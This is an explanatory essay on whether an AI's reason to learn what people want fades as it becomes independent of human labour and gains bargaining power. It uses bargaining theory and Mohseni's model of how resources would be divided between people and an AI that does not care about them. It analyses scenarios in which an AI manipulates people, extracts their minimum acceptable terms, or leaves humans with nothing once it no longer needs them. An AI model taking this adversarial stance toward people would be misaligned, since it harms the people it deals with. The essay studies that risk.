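# Does an AI's incentive to model human preferences weaken as it gains bargaining power?

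## What do modelling preferences and bargaining power mean here?

Modelling people's preferences means forming an accurate picture of what they want and what they would trade for it. People usually do this because they need something from others. A shop finds out what its customers like because they can buy elsewhere, and an employer finds out what its staff will put up with because they can leave. Bargaining theory, the economics of markets and political science all contain versions of this idea. It matters for AI because a capable AI system, or a company or state that relies on one, may come to need far less from people than employers and governments have so far. Whether a party still has a reason to model people's preferences as its bargaining power grows depends a good deal on what "bargaining power" covers and on what one hopes the modelling will lead to.

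An AI that runs a data centre can schedule the computing and detect faults, but it needs technicians to swap failed drives and plug in cables. If they resign, the machines fail one by one. The AI therefore has a practical reason to learn which shifts the technicians dislike and what pay would keep them. If robots later become able to do most of this work, the AI will lose much less by misjudging what the technicians want, even if their preferences haven't changed.

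Early versions of such robots exist. In August 2026, Techstrong IT reported that Meta was testing machines from Watney Robotics, ABB and Kinova at sites in Iowa and Ohio, on jobs that include connecting network cables, restarting servers and reseating hardware. Technicians are still needed for now, because the robots depend on human supervision and are limited by their speed and battery life. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, the inventory robots that Meta already runs can struggle with corners and cables.

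### Knowing, acting and caring

Suppose the technicians hate night shifts and would work them only for 20% more pay. An AI that can predict this knows something about their preferences. If it also changes the rota when the technicians change their minds, it shows responsiveness, which is how much one party's actions change when another's preferences change. If it would spare them the night shifts even when their resignation would not harm it, it cares about them, meaning that it gives weight to their welfare as an end in itself. The usual symbol for that weight is α, which runs from 0 (no weight on human welfare) to 1 (weight on nothing else).

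Each of these can occur without the others. A confidence trickster may know a victim's wishes better than the victim's family does. A manager may care deeply about the staff and be wrong about what they want. A legal limit on night work gives the technicians what they want even though nobody at the data centre has modelled their preferences. But the limit is not responsive, because it would stay in place if the technicians came to prefer nights.

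Knowledge is the easiest of the three to test, because we can compare an AI's predictions with what people later choose. Testing responsiveness takes an experiment in which only people's preferences change. Care is much harder to establish, because an observer has to rule out every other benefit the AI could get from behaving kindly, including the benefit of seeming kind. None of this requires a view on whether AI systems have feelings. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats the preferences of both humans and AI systems as a summary of what they reliably do, which is enough for an analysis of bargaining.

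Modelling people's preferences accurately takes effort, so a party needs a reason to do it. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, point out that people probably cannot fully state their preferences about broad matters and may not be fully conscious of them. People may also have reason to misstate their preferences where interests conflict. For example, a technician negotiating over pay can gain by hinting at a better outside offer than she has.

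### Reasons to learn what someone else wants

The most familiar reason to model other people's preferences is to get their cooperation for less money. An employer who knows the lowest pay its technicians will accept need not offer more, and may not need to know anything else about them for this purpose. To make the technicians more productive, the employer has to know more, such as which tools suit them and how they like to divide the work. Another reason is to avoid punishment. People can strike, sue, vote or sabotage, so it helps to know what would provoke them.

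Manipulation is another reason to model preferences. Someone who wants the technicians to sign a contract they would reject on reflection will study their fears and blind spots. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some capabilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce, and understanding another party's preferences is plausibly one of these. Lastly, a party may want to know what people want because it cares about them, and it then has reason to learn even about wishes that don't affect any trade.

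Robots affect these reasons differently. The AI needs less human cooperation and has less human work to improve, so the ordinary employer's motives weaken. Fear of punishment lasts as long as the technicians can do damage. Manipulation remains worthwhile while the AI wants something from people that it can get more easily by persuasion than by other means, such as a town's consent to a second building. Care does not depend on people having leverage over the AI. The incentive to model preferences could therefore survive as the AI gains power, but what it has reason to learn could change, since tricking a person requires knowing different things about them than helping them does.

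### How a bargain divides the gains

Bargaining theory starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose the AI and the technicians together produce 100 units of money a day. If they don't agree, the AI can produce 20 on its own and the technicians can earn 10 in other jobs. An agreement therefore creates an extra 70 units a day.

A party's reservation value is the least it will accept in return for cooperating. Here the technicians' reservation value is 10, the same as their disagreement point, but the two can differ. If the technicians wanted 5 units to make up for unpleasant work, their disagreement point would still be 10, but they would refuse any wage below 15.

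Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, addressed how two sides will divide a gain like the 70 here by setting out four conditions that any reasonable settlement should meet. No other available deal should make both sides better off. If the two sides' positions are symmetrical, the settlement should be too. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen should not change the deal they choose. The units used to measure each side's satisfaction should not affect the settlement. Nash proved that only one settlement meets all four conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points.

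If x is the AI's share, the AI gains x − 20 and the technicians gain (100 − x) − 10, so Nash's solution maximises (x − 20)(90 − x). The maximum is at x = 55, which gives the AI 55 and the technicians 45. Each side gains 35, and the product is 1,225. A division of 60 and 40 would give gains of 40 and 30, and a product of only 1,200. When both sides value money in proportion to its amount, as here, Nash's solution always gives them equal monetary gains.

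Nash assumed that the bargainers were equal in skill and that each had "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". This assumption matters here because the theory describes how two parties who already understand each other would divide the gains, and leaves open whether either would make the effort to learn the other's preferences. In Nash's own example, knowing those preferences enlarges the gains as well as helping to divide them. Bill and Jack have nine small objects between them and no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. They would be unlikely to find that swap without knowing each other's valuations.

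Real bargainers are seldom equally matched. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped Nash's symmetry condition but kept the rest, and worked out which solutions remain. Each gives the two sides bargaining weights that add up to 1 and maximises a weighted product. In the data centre example, if the AI's weight is p, that product is (x − 20)<sup>p</sup>(90 − x)<sup>1−p</sup>. The AI then gets its disagreement point plus a fraction p of the gains, or 20 + 70p. When p is one half, the AI gets 55, as in Nash's solution.

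*Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) reviews models in which the weights reflect patience, so that the side that minds delay less gets more, and others in which they reflect each side's chance of making the proposal. Under the second interpretation, if the AI has an 80% chance of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gets 90 when it proposes and 20 when the technicians do. Its average is 76, the same as it would get with a weight of 0.8 (20 + 0.8 × 70). With a weight of 1, the AI always makes the offer and the technicians get only their reservation value.

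| Situation | AI without an agreement | Technicians without an agreement | AI's weight | Division (AI–technicians) | AI's loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 55–45 | 35 |
| Robots do many of the repairs | 60 | 10 | 0.5 | 75–25 | 15 |
| AI usually makes the offer | 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 76–24 | 56 |
| AI always makes the offer | 20 | 10 | 1 | 90–10 | 70 |
| Technicians find better jobs elsewhere | 20 | 30 | 0.5 | 45–55 | 25 |
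| Technicians can shut the site | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 45–55 | 45 |

Robots and a stronger hand in the negotiation lead to almost the same division, 75–25 and 76–24, so the technicians could hardly tell from their pay alone which had happened. But the AI loses 15 from a breakdown if it has robots and 56 if it doesn't, so misjudging the technicians and driving them away is much worse for it without robots. This affects the value of information, which is how much better a party expects to do by learning something before it acts.

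### What bargaining power consists of

CORE Econ's *Property and power*, a unit of an economics textbook, defines bargaining power as one side's advantage over the other in claiming the economic rents that their dealings create. CORE Econ's *Glossary* defines a rent as what someone gains over their next-best alternative, so the rents in the data centre add up to 70. A party can get that advantage by needing the other side less, by having more influence over how the rents are divided, or by being able to hurt the other side. The term "bargaining power" is best used to cover all of these.

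Independence, written θ, is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without human cooperation. It is 0.2 at the start of the example and 0.6 once the robots arrive. At 0.9, the AI could produce 90 alone and the technicians could earn 10 elsewhere, so the two sides would gain nothing from an agreement.

Bargaining weight determines both how the two sides divide the gains and how much the weaker side's alternatives matter. In a worked case from CORE Econ's *Changing the rules*, an employer makes the offer and the worker gets 1 unit more than their outside option. When that option rises from 50 to 80, the worker's result rises from 51 to 81 and the employer's falls from 169 to 139, so the worker keeps the whole improvement. With equal weights, by contrast, the technicians who find jobs worth 20 more end up only 10 better off.

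The ability to harm the other side affects the division by changing the disagreement point. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the earlier theory to situations in which threats play a part. In the table, technicians who can shut the site move the division from 55–45 to 45–55 without actually shutting it. The AI might have threats too. If it could get other employers to shun the technicians, leaving them nothing to fall back on, equal weights would give 60–40. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, and Mohseni stresses that this can be lower than what that side had before the two met.

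In sociology, Emerson (1962) proposed a similar account in *Power-Dependence Relations*, in which A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants the things that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get them elsewhere. Power in this sense is a property of a relation, so a claim that an AI is powerful is incomplete unless it specifies over whom. A can also have a great deal of power over B without ever using it.

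Emerson's account needs two equations because each side depends on the other. The robots give the AI another way to get its servers repaired, so it depends less on the technicians, and they have less power over it. The technicians may still depend on the AI for their wages as much as before. If so, the AI's power over them hasn't changed, but its power advantage has grown, which is Emerson's term for the difference between its power over them and their power over it.

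Emerson listed four ways such a relation can move back towards balance. The weaker side can want less of what the stronger side offers, or find it elsewhere. The stronger side can come to want more of what the weaker side supplies, or lose its alternative sources, which usually takes a coalition. Coalitions matter because θ measures independence from people as a whole. A firm that could replace any one technician tomorrow still depends heavily on all of them together. A union turns that joint dependence into leverage, meaning something people can withhold or a penalty they can impose.

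Emerson also described a response that leaves the imbalance in place, which he called cost reduction. The weaker side may change its own values so that the stronger side's demands hurt less. Technicians who cannot refuse night shifts may in time stop minding them. An AI that modelled their preferences at that point could be perfectly accurate, but its own power would have helped to produce those preferences.

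Emerson's notion of dependence is broad enough to include the wish to avoid harm, so it can cover threats. It still helps to count the ability to cause harm separately, because people can keep that ability after their work is no longer needed. For example, technicians replaced by robots may still know how to cut the power.

Some papers use "bargaining power" for the weight alone. In Mohseni, the term covers advantages such as patience, commitment and speed of action, while independence and the costs of conflict have their own symbols. An AI can gain bargaining power in this narrow sense and still need people as much as ever.

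### Who the stronger party is

An AI is a bargaining party in its own right only if it acts as though it had goals, and those goals can differ from its owner's. In the tests in Iowa and Ohio, Meta is the party that stands to need fewer technicians. If AI remains a tool, Mohseni treats whoever controls it as the other party, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else. The same applies to a state that uses AI to do the work of its officials or soldiers.

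The answer can depend on whether we mean the AI or the company that owns it. An AI that maintains its own servers might need nobody, but the company would still need paying customers, an electricity supplier and officials to grant permits. If Meta used robots to maintain its servers, it would depend less on its technicians but still need its users as much as before.

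## When does it pay the stronger side to learn what the weaker side wants?

So far, we have assumed that the AI at the data centre knows its technicians could earn 10 units a day elsewhere. Employers seldom know such a figure, and whether finding it out is worth the effort depends on how much the AI stands to lose by guessing. A small model, which is an original illustration rather than a published result, shows how this loss changes as the AI gains independence or bargaining weight. Its main use is to separate the effects of those two changes.

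### A model of the incentive to learn

The AI's output counts as 1 with human help and θ without it, so human cooperation is worth v = 1 − θ to the AI. The technicians count as a single person with a reservation value t. The AI does not know t and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With probability p, the AI makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Otherwise the technicians, who know v, make one.

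Suppose the AI makes the offer without knowing t. The technicians accept a wage w whenever t is below w, which has probability w, and the AI then keeps v − w. Its expected gain is therefore w(v − w). A higher wage makes acceptance more likely but leaves less for the AI. The expected gain is highest at w = v/2, where it equals v²/4.

An AI that knows t can do better. It offers exactly t if t is below v and makes no offer if t is above v, because hiring would then cost more than it brings in. It gains v − t from each deal. Its average gain over all possible values of t, including those that lead to no deal, is v²/2.

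The rest of the time the technicians make the offer. They ask for v, the most the AI would pay, as long as v is more than t. The AI gains nothing from such a deal, whether or not it knows t. So knowing t is worth v²/4 when the AI makes the offer and nothing when it doesn't, which gives an average of

p(1 − θ)²/4.

At the data centre, full output was 100 units a day and θ began at 0.2. An AI that always makes the offer but knows nothing about t would offer 40. The technicians would refuse 60% of the time, and the AI would gain an average of 16 units a day. Knowing t would raise that gain to 32, so the knowledge is worth 16. Once robots raise θ to 0.6, the AI would gain 4 without the knowledge and 8 with it. The robots halve the AI's dependence on the technicians but cut the value of knowing t by three quarters, from 16 to 4. The value falls this steeply because the AI gains less from each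 deal and fewer wages are low enough to make a deal worthwhile.

Greater bargaining weight has the opposite effect. An AI that never makes the offer gains nothing from knowing how little the technicians would accept, and an AI that always makes it gains twice as much from knowing this as one that makes it half the time. "More bargaining power" can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to learn, depending on which of the two changes it refers to.

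| Independence (θ) | Value of knowing t if p = 1 | If p = 0.5 | If p = θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.032 |
| 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 | 0.0023 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column covers the case in which the AI's independence and bargaining weight rise together. Mohseni assumes that both grow with the AI's capability, though he does not derive this from anything more basic. If they grow in step, so that p = θ, the incentive to learn rises at first, peaks when θ is one third and then falls to zero. The incentive is weak at the start because the AI has no say over the terms, though it badly needs the technicians, and it disappears by the end because the AI no longer needs them, though it can then dictate terms.

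The incentive peaks at a different point if bargaining weight p and θ grow at different speeds. If p lags behind θ, for example with p = θ², the incentive is greatest when θ is one half. If the AI gets all the bargaining weight while it still needs people for nearly everything, the incentive jumps and then declines. In every case, the incentive falls to zero as θ approaches 1, because the (1 − θ)² term vanishes whatever p is.

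### The cost of learning

The AI will learn t only if the benefit exceeds the cost c, which happens when θ is below 1 − 2√(c/p). With p = 1 and a cost of 0.02, or 2 units a day at the data centre, the AI stops learning once θ passes about 0.72. With a cost of 0.001, it stops at about 0.94. If p = θ, there is also a lower limit, and at a cost of 0.02 the AI learns only while θ is between about 0.10 and 0.65.

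More capable AI is likely to make it cheaper to learn what the weaker side wants, so the incentive could last longer than the table suggests. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across the other tests and performance levels it examined, the factor ranged from 9 to 900, although the fastest falls were recent and may not last.

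Market research already shows some of the effect. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed homeowners about windows and doors. An interview with an AI costs about a fifth as much as one with a professional moderator. Spending about $5,000 on each method produced 139 usable interviews with the AI and 24 with human moderators. For the same money, the AI interviews uncovered more customer needs, though people sounded more engaged when talking to a human.

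Each AI interview cost about $33, including $20 for the interview platform and $10 for the person who answered the questions. Cheaper computing can reduce the platform cost but not the payment to the person, so there is a limit to how far it can lower the cost of asking people what they want.

An AI can get below that floor by predicting people's answers instead of asking. Companies now build "digital twins", language models that use a person's earlier interviews or survey answers to answer as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that some twins reproduce people's answers to a large American social survey 86% as often as those people repeat their own answers. Questions about products and prices, which are closer to a reservation value, have proved harder to predict. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small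 language model answered 56–57% of them exactly right when it had each person's full survey, and 62–63% when it had a shorter selection of the relevant evidence.

Longer conversations may not close that gap. Deng and colleagues found that twins built from AI interviews predicted people's reactions to advertisements better than twins built from demographic facts alone, but no better than twins built from a fixed list of questions. So for now, an AI can easily get a rough idea of what someone will accept, but not the exact knowledge of t that the model assumes.

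There is also a limit to how far falling costs can preserve the AI's incentive to learn t. The value of knowing t shrinks with the square of the AI's dependence, so each time that dependence falls tenfold, the cost must fall a hundredfold for learning t to stay worthwhile. Costs could well fall that fast for some years. But at θ = 1 the value is exactly zero, so an AI with no other motive would not learn t at even a trivial cost.

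### Who gains from the knowledge

In the model, technicians are worse off when the AI knows exactly t, the lowest pay they would accept. An AI that doesn't know t offers v/2, so technicians who would have worked for less get more than their minimum, and a technician's expected gain is v²/8. An AI that knows t never offers more than t, so the expected gain is zero.

The chance of a deal doubles from v/2 to v because the AI no longer loses technicians by offering too little. Half of the AI's gain comes from these extra deals, and the other half comes from paying less to technicians who would have taken the job anyway. When θ is 0.2, technicians get a deal 80% of the time instead of 40%, but their average gain drops from 8 units a day to zero.

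Less precise knowledge can have a different result. Suppose the AI produces nothing on its own and learns only whether the technicians' reservation value is above or below 50. If it is below 50, the AI offers 50, as it would have without the information. If it is above 50, the AI raises its offer to 75, and some technicians who would have refused 50 now accept.

| What the AI knows about t | Chance of a deal | AI's expected gain | Technicians' expected gain |
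|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| Whether it is above or below 50 | 75% | 31.3 | 15.6 |
| Its exact value | 100% | 50 | 0 |

Both sides gain if the AI learns roughly what the weaker side wants, but the AI has much more reason to want exact knowledge. Exact knowledge is worth up to 25 to the AI but raises the two sides' joint gains by only 12.5. Rough knowledge is worth at most 6.3 to the AI and raises joint gains by 9.4.

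Wernerfelt (2010), in *Inefficient Pre-Bargaining Search*, proved a rule about how hard a bargainer searches for the other side's reservation value, which holds for any bargaining procedure. The bargainer compares the cost of searching with its own gain and ignores the effect on the other side. It therefore searches more than is best for the two sides together if the other side expects to do worse when the bargainer is informed, and less if the other side expects to do better.

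Wernerfelt's rule implies that a bargainer will always search too much if being informed lets it take the whole gain. One of his examples closely matches the model above, with p at one half. Each side has an even chance of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the seller can find out exactly how much the buyer would pay. When the buyer makes the offer, she does equally well whether or not the seller is informed. When an informed seller makes it, she gets nothing, so the seller searches too much. In another example, the procedure is the same but the seller gets only a noisy hint. The buyer then does very slightly better on average, and the seller searches slightly too little.

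If nearly every worthwhile deal would go through anyway, learning what the weaker side wants creates few new deals and mostly moves money from one side to the other. An employer with many willing applicants is in roughly this position, so what it learns about them will mainly help it pay them less.

These results assume that the other side sees what the search finds, and that the bargainer decides on its search before it knows what the deal is worth to it. Wernerfelt accepts that both assumptions are restrictive. If the bargainer already knows what the deal is worth, a thorough search can reveal how much it wants the deal, which gives it a reason to search less. For example, an AI that surveyed its technicians every week might reveal to them how much it needed them.

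In a simple experiment, language models produced much the same pattern as the theoretical model. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had pairs of identical language models bargain over the price of a single good. In some runs the two agents knew only whether a mutually profitable price existed, and in others they knew each other's exact limits. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange just one offer and one reply, sellers responding to a buyer's offer got 27.4% of the gains without exact information and 0.4% with it. With four messages, exact information raised the rate of agreement from 70% to 93%, but a score for how evenly the agents divided the gains, where 1 means an equal split, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. Both agents received the information in these runs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the proposer's knowledge, but the responder's loss matches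 the theoretical model's prediction.

People who expect to lose from being understood have good reason to hide what they would accept. Wernerfelt mentions firms that let only their purchasing department have contact with suppliers. Such secrecy makes it harder for the stronger side to learn what the weaker side wants, and it can also block rough knowledge that would benefit both sides.

### Offers with several parts

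Knowing how much workers value the terms of a job other than wages can help an employer in a less hostile way. Suppose better safety equipment would cost the AI 2 units a day, and the technicians would give up 5 units a day in wages to have it. An AI that knows this can buy the equipment and pay 5 units less in wages, saving 3 units a day compared with an AI that doesn't.

The AI now has a reason to find out what the technicians value and to provide it, but they may not end up better off. If the AI always makes the offer and knows the least they would accept, it keeps all 3 units, and the technicians are safer but poorer, with no net gain. They would get part of the 3 units only if they had some bargaining power of their own or if the AI were unsure of that minimum.

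This incentive also weakens as the AI becomes independent, though more slowly. The AI saves 3 only if it employs the technicians. An AI that knows their reservation value hires them about 80% of the time when θ is 0.2 and about 40% of the time when θ is 0.6, so the expected saving halves, from roughly 2.4 to 1.2, while the value of knowing the reservation value falls to a quarter of its earlier level. An AI that gradually comes to need less human labour would therefore lose interest in pushing wages down sooner than in finding cheap ways to make the work more attractive, but both motives disappear when it no longer hires anyone.

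Some preferences don't affect the terms people will accept. The technicians may care about the river that supplies the site's cooling water, but if they would do the same work for the same pay whatever happened to it, the AI saves nothing by knowing how they feel. If some of them would resign over the river, their concern becomes part of their reservation value and is worth learning. The AI gains nothing by learning the preferences of people downstream who have nothing it needs. A purely self-interested AI could therefore know its technicians' views on shift patterns in detail without knowing what they want for their town.

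Bargainers can find a good package without first studying each other. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which people negotiated over several issues at once. They often traded the most valuable set of issues even though they lacked information about individual ones, but only when they could make deals on whole bundles. Extra information led to more agreements when there was little to gain, but in other cases it backfired because people took more risks.

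Detailed knowledge seems to help more when the possible trades are more complicated. When the agents in the study by Erdogan and colleagues exchanged two kinds of goods, several of the strongest models created more value if they knew only which good the other side preferred than if they knew exactly how much it valued each. With ten kinds of goods, exact knowledge improved the best offers made by each of the ten models, and nine of them achieved larger total gains. GPT-5.1 went from 64% to 80% of the maximum. Conversation partly made up for a lack of knowledge. Extending it from two messages to twelve added about 31 percentage points for GPT-5.1 agents that initially knew nothing about each other's values, but only about 3 for agents that already knew everything about them.

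### When the weaker side can learn

In the model, only the AI has anything to find out, which may overstate the value of the right to make a final offer. *Bargaining and Information Acquisition* (Chatterjee, Dong and Hoshino, 2025) analyses a case in which the party that receives the offer can investigate. A seller knows whether an object has a high or a low value for the buyer, and names a price. The buyer doesn't know the value, but after hearing the price she can pay for a check that will either confirm that it is high or reveal nothing. As the cost of the check approaches zero, the buyer gets the entire gain from the trade. The possibility of checking holds the price down, even though she never pays for the check.

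Learning therefore strengthens whichever side can do it easily, and that may not be the side that makes the offers. If technicians could easily verify what a contract was worth to them, such as whether the site was as safe as the AI claimed, the AI could not rely on taking all the gains. AI tools that make it easier for an employer to study its workers might also make it easier for the workers to study the employer. The result is limited, though, because the buyer is learning about the object and not about the seller's wishes. It offers technicians no protection against an AI that has already worked out the least they would accept for a job they fully understand.

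Reading an offer takes effort, which can also help the side that receives it. *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2020) models a buyer who has to make an effort to attend to both the product and the price. The two sides reach no deal if this takes a lot of effort, but if it takes little, they trade and the buyer keeps some of the gain. In the simple model, an informed proposer would leave her with nothing.

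### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the AI makes the best use of what it knows. A decision-maker acting alone can never lose by having more information, because it can ignore it. A bargainer can lose if the information changes how it behaves, and language models often have. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) let five models haggle for up to six rounds. Sometimes one side knew both reservation prices while the other knew only the range containing its opponent's. In all five models, the uninformed side got more than half of the gains. Uninformed GPT-5.5 sellers took 67%, compared with 50% when both sides knew everything. The informed agents made softer opening demands than the uninformed ones and conceded more.

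In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) also found that agents can understand the other side's priorities without benefiting from it. They tested Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 in negotiations over a car with ten contract terms, and gave some agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the summary early on, but when only the seller had one, the seller did worse and the buyer did better than when neither did. The final agreements followed the first price that either side mentioned more closely than the two sides' actual priorities.

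An AI that can't profit from knowing what the other side wants has less reason to find out than the formula implies. But AIs will probably get better at using this knowledge. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its bargaining profits, it became a stronger but less honest negotiator. In the two-good trades that Erdogan and colleagues studied, exact knowledge of the other side's preferences already helped GPT-6 Sol agents take more for themselves. In markets that gave the second agent more room to exploit the first, the second agent's gain rose by 11 percentage points of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 23. People may err in the opposite direction, since *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency* reports that laboratory bargainers greatly overvalued such information.

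Real negotiations also rarely end with a single offer that nobody can revise. In *Bargaining and news*, Daley and Green studied a buyer who makes frequent offers while gradually learning about the seller, and found that the buyer gains nothing from being able to negotiate a better price. Longer talks also helped the weaker side in some of the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues. With full information and six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers who had to respond first got 33% of the gains, up from 0.4% with two messages. Grok 4.7 sellers in the same position got only 17%. To the extent that people can make counteroffers, the single-offer model exaggerates both the AI's incentive to learn their reservation value and the harm they suffer when it does.

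The incentive to learn also depends on how much the stronger side already knows. The model assumes complete ignorance at the start, with every value of t equally likely. In *Information Collection in Bargaining* (Li 2008), a bargainer who is unsure how patient the other side is can delay the talks to gather information. He does all his information gathering before his first offer, and for a wide range of preferences he gathers none if he is already fairly sure how patient the other side is. An AI that had employed the same technicians for years might therefore stop studying them long before it could do without them, and would then be slow to notice if their wishes changed.

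The AI in the model also knows exactly what human cooperation is worth to it. Guo argues in *Gathering Information Before Negotiation* that some standard results about who gains from which bargaining advantages can reverse if the parties first have to find out what a trade is worth to them. The model also fixes how independent the AI is of its technicians, although an AI that discovers how much they want may respond by ordering robots. Finally, the technicians can only refuse to work, not damage the site, and the AI gives no weight to their welfare, so it has none of the reasons to understand them that could outlast its need for their labour.

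## What reason remains once an AI no longer needs people?

An AI that can do all of people's work may still have reason to take them into account, because they might be able to damage it or it might care what happens to them. Mohseni's model includes both possibilities, along with the AI's need for human work. It concerns how much people receive compared with what they had before AI. It assumes that the AI already knows how people value resources and what they would accept, so it doesn't directly show how hard an AI would try to find out. But an AI that loses nothing by treating people badly has no practical reason to learn what they want, so we can see which reasons for learning would remain by working out what the AI stands to lose.

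### How the model divides resources

People and the AI share one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. If people get a share x, their welfare is 1 − e<sup>−sx</sup>, where s measures how productive resources are when people use them. Extra resources always help people, but less so the more they already have. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. AI raises s by improving technology. People then need only a share x<sub>h</sub> = 1/s to be as well off as before, which is 20% if s is 5.

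The AI uses its share of resources to pursue its own goals, and its capability, κ, is how much it achieves with each unit. It achieves this much only if people receive enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they receive less, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ of what it would have been, where θ is again its independence from people.

A breakdown in bargaining can leave both sides worse off than if they had never met. People lose a fraction δ of their old welfare, perhaps in a fight or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. The AI loses a fraction γ of what it could produce with all the resources and full human help. The AI weights human welfare by α and its own goals by 1 − α. If α = 0, it gives people resources only in exchange for something.

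### What people can get from an AI that doesn't care

Suppose an AI doesn't care about people and, for now, that people can't harm it. It achieves κ(1 − x) with their help and κθ without it, so it gains from cooperation only if x is below 1 − θ. When θ is 0.6, it would give up at most 40% of the resources, and when θ is 0.9, at most 10%.

If s is 5, people need 20% of the resources to match their old level. By Mohseni's Theorem 1, exchange can then keep them above that level only while θ is below 0.8, provided that sustaining their work takes no more than 20% of the resources. If it takes 30%, the limit on θ drops to 0.7.

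Capability does not affect this limit, because κ multiplies both what the AI achieves with people and what it achieves alone. An AI a thousand times more capable would give people the same maximum share if it depended on them just as much.

Below the limit, an agreement that leaves people better off than before AI is possible, but the two sides may not reach it. Under Theorem 2, as the AI's bargaining weight approaches 1, the AI gives people the larger of what they would have after a breakdown and what keeps them working. Suppose that keeping them working takes 5% of the resources and that a breakdown would leave them half as well off as before AI. Even an AI that could produce nothing without people would then give them only about 7.6% of the resources, which leaves them just that well off. If a breakdown would instead leave them with 10% of their old welfare, they would get 5% of the resources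 and about a third of their old welfare.

Theorem 2 holds because, as in any bargain, people can count only on their disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal. The AI's dependence on people determines the most it would give them, but an AI that dictates terms doesn't need to give that much.

Bargaining weight can therefore become a problem long before independence does. Mohseni traces an imagined path on which capability, independence, bargaining weight and the human cost of a breakdown all rise together. People on this path need a third of the resources. Exchange stops keeping them above their old level when θ is only about 0.34, although an agreement that would keep them above it remains possible until θ reaches 0.67. Across 16,384 other combinations of values, such an agreement was possible in 62.3% of cases, but people and an uncaring AI reached one in only 36.8%.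 These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of what will happen.

Theorem 4 shows in general that the share people get never rises when θ, δ or the AI's bargaining weight rises, whether or not the AI cares about people. A higher θ reduces what the AI loses by giving people less. A higher δ leaves people with less to fall back on, so they accept worse terms. Greater bargaining weight gives the AI more of whatever there is to divide.

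An AI that gains bargaining weight while it still needs human work could thus understand people better than before and pay them less. In the hiring example, an AI that made more of the offers gained more by learning the least its technicians would accept. By Theorem 4, greater bargaining weight never raises what people receive. If the AI instead becomes more independent of people, its motives to learn about them and to pay them both weaken.

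### How much care would make up for lost dependence

Once θ reaches 1, every unit of resources that people receive is a loss to the AI's own goals. If people also can't harm the AI, only the AI's care for them can keep them above their old level. Theorem 3 gives the amount of care required.

To restore people to their old welfare of 0.63, the AI must give them 20% of the resources, which sets back its own goals by 0.2κ. It will accept this only if that welfare, weighted by α, exceeds the loss, weighted by 1 − α. If κ is 10, the loss is 2 and α must be above 0.76. This minimum applies however the two sides bargain.

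An AI with full bargaining weight needs to care more than that, because it can choose the exact share people get. It gives people resources until the next unit would be worth more to it when used for its own goals than for human welfare. When people have 20%, an extra unit raises their welfare at a rate of about 1.84, while the same unit would serve the AI's goals at a rate of κ. The AI will therefore go beyond 20% only if α × 1.84 is greater than (1 − α) × κ. At κ = 10, α has to be about 0.84, which means the AI gives human welfare more than five times the weight of its own goals. At κ = 100, α has to be about 0.98, or more than fifty times the weight.

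| Capability (κ) | Least care that could be enough, however the sides bargain | Care required if the AI has full bargaining weight | The same, if the AI's goals don't gain value with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.35 |

These numbers depend on the units in which we measure human welfare and the AI's goals, so an α of 0.84 means little by itself. The tendency towards 1 holds whatever the units, but it relies on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The premise is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit, compared with what the unit is worth to people at their old level of welfare. A familiar argument in AI safety, that almost any open-ended goal is easier to pursue with more resources, supports part of the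 premise, but it doesn't establish that the value of those resources keeps growing with capability.

The last column of the table shows that if it doesn't grow, the care required stays at 0.35 however capable the AI becomes. An AI might also have a goal that it can complete, such as keeping a fixed number of machines running. If it needed only 70% of the resources for this, it would lose nothing by giving people the other 30%, and the slightest care would be enough.

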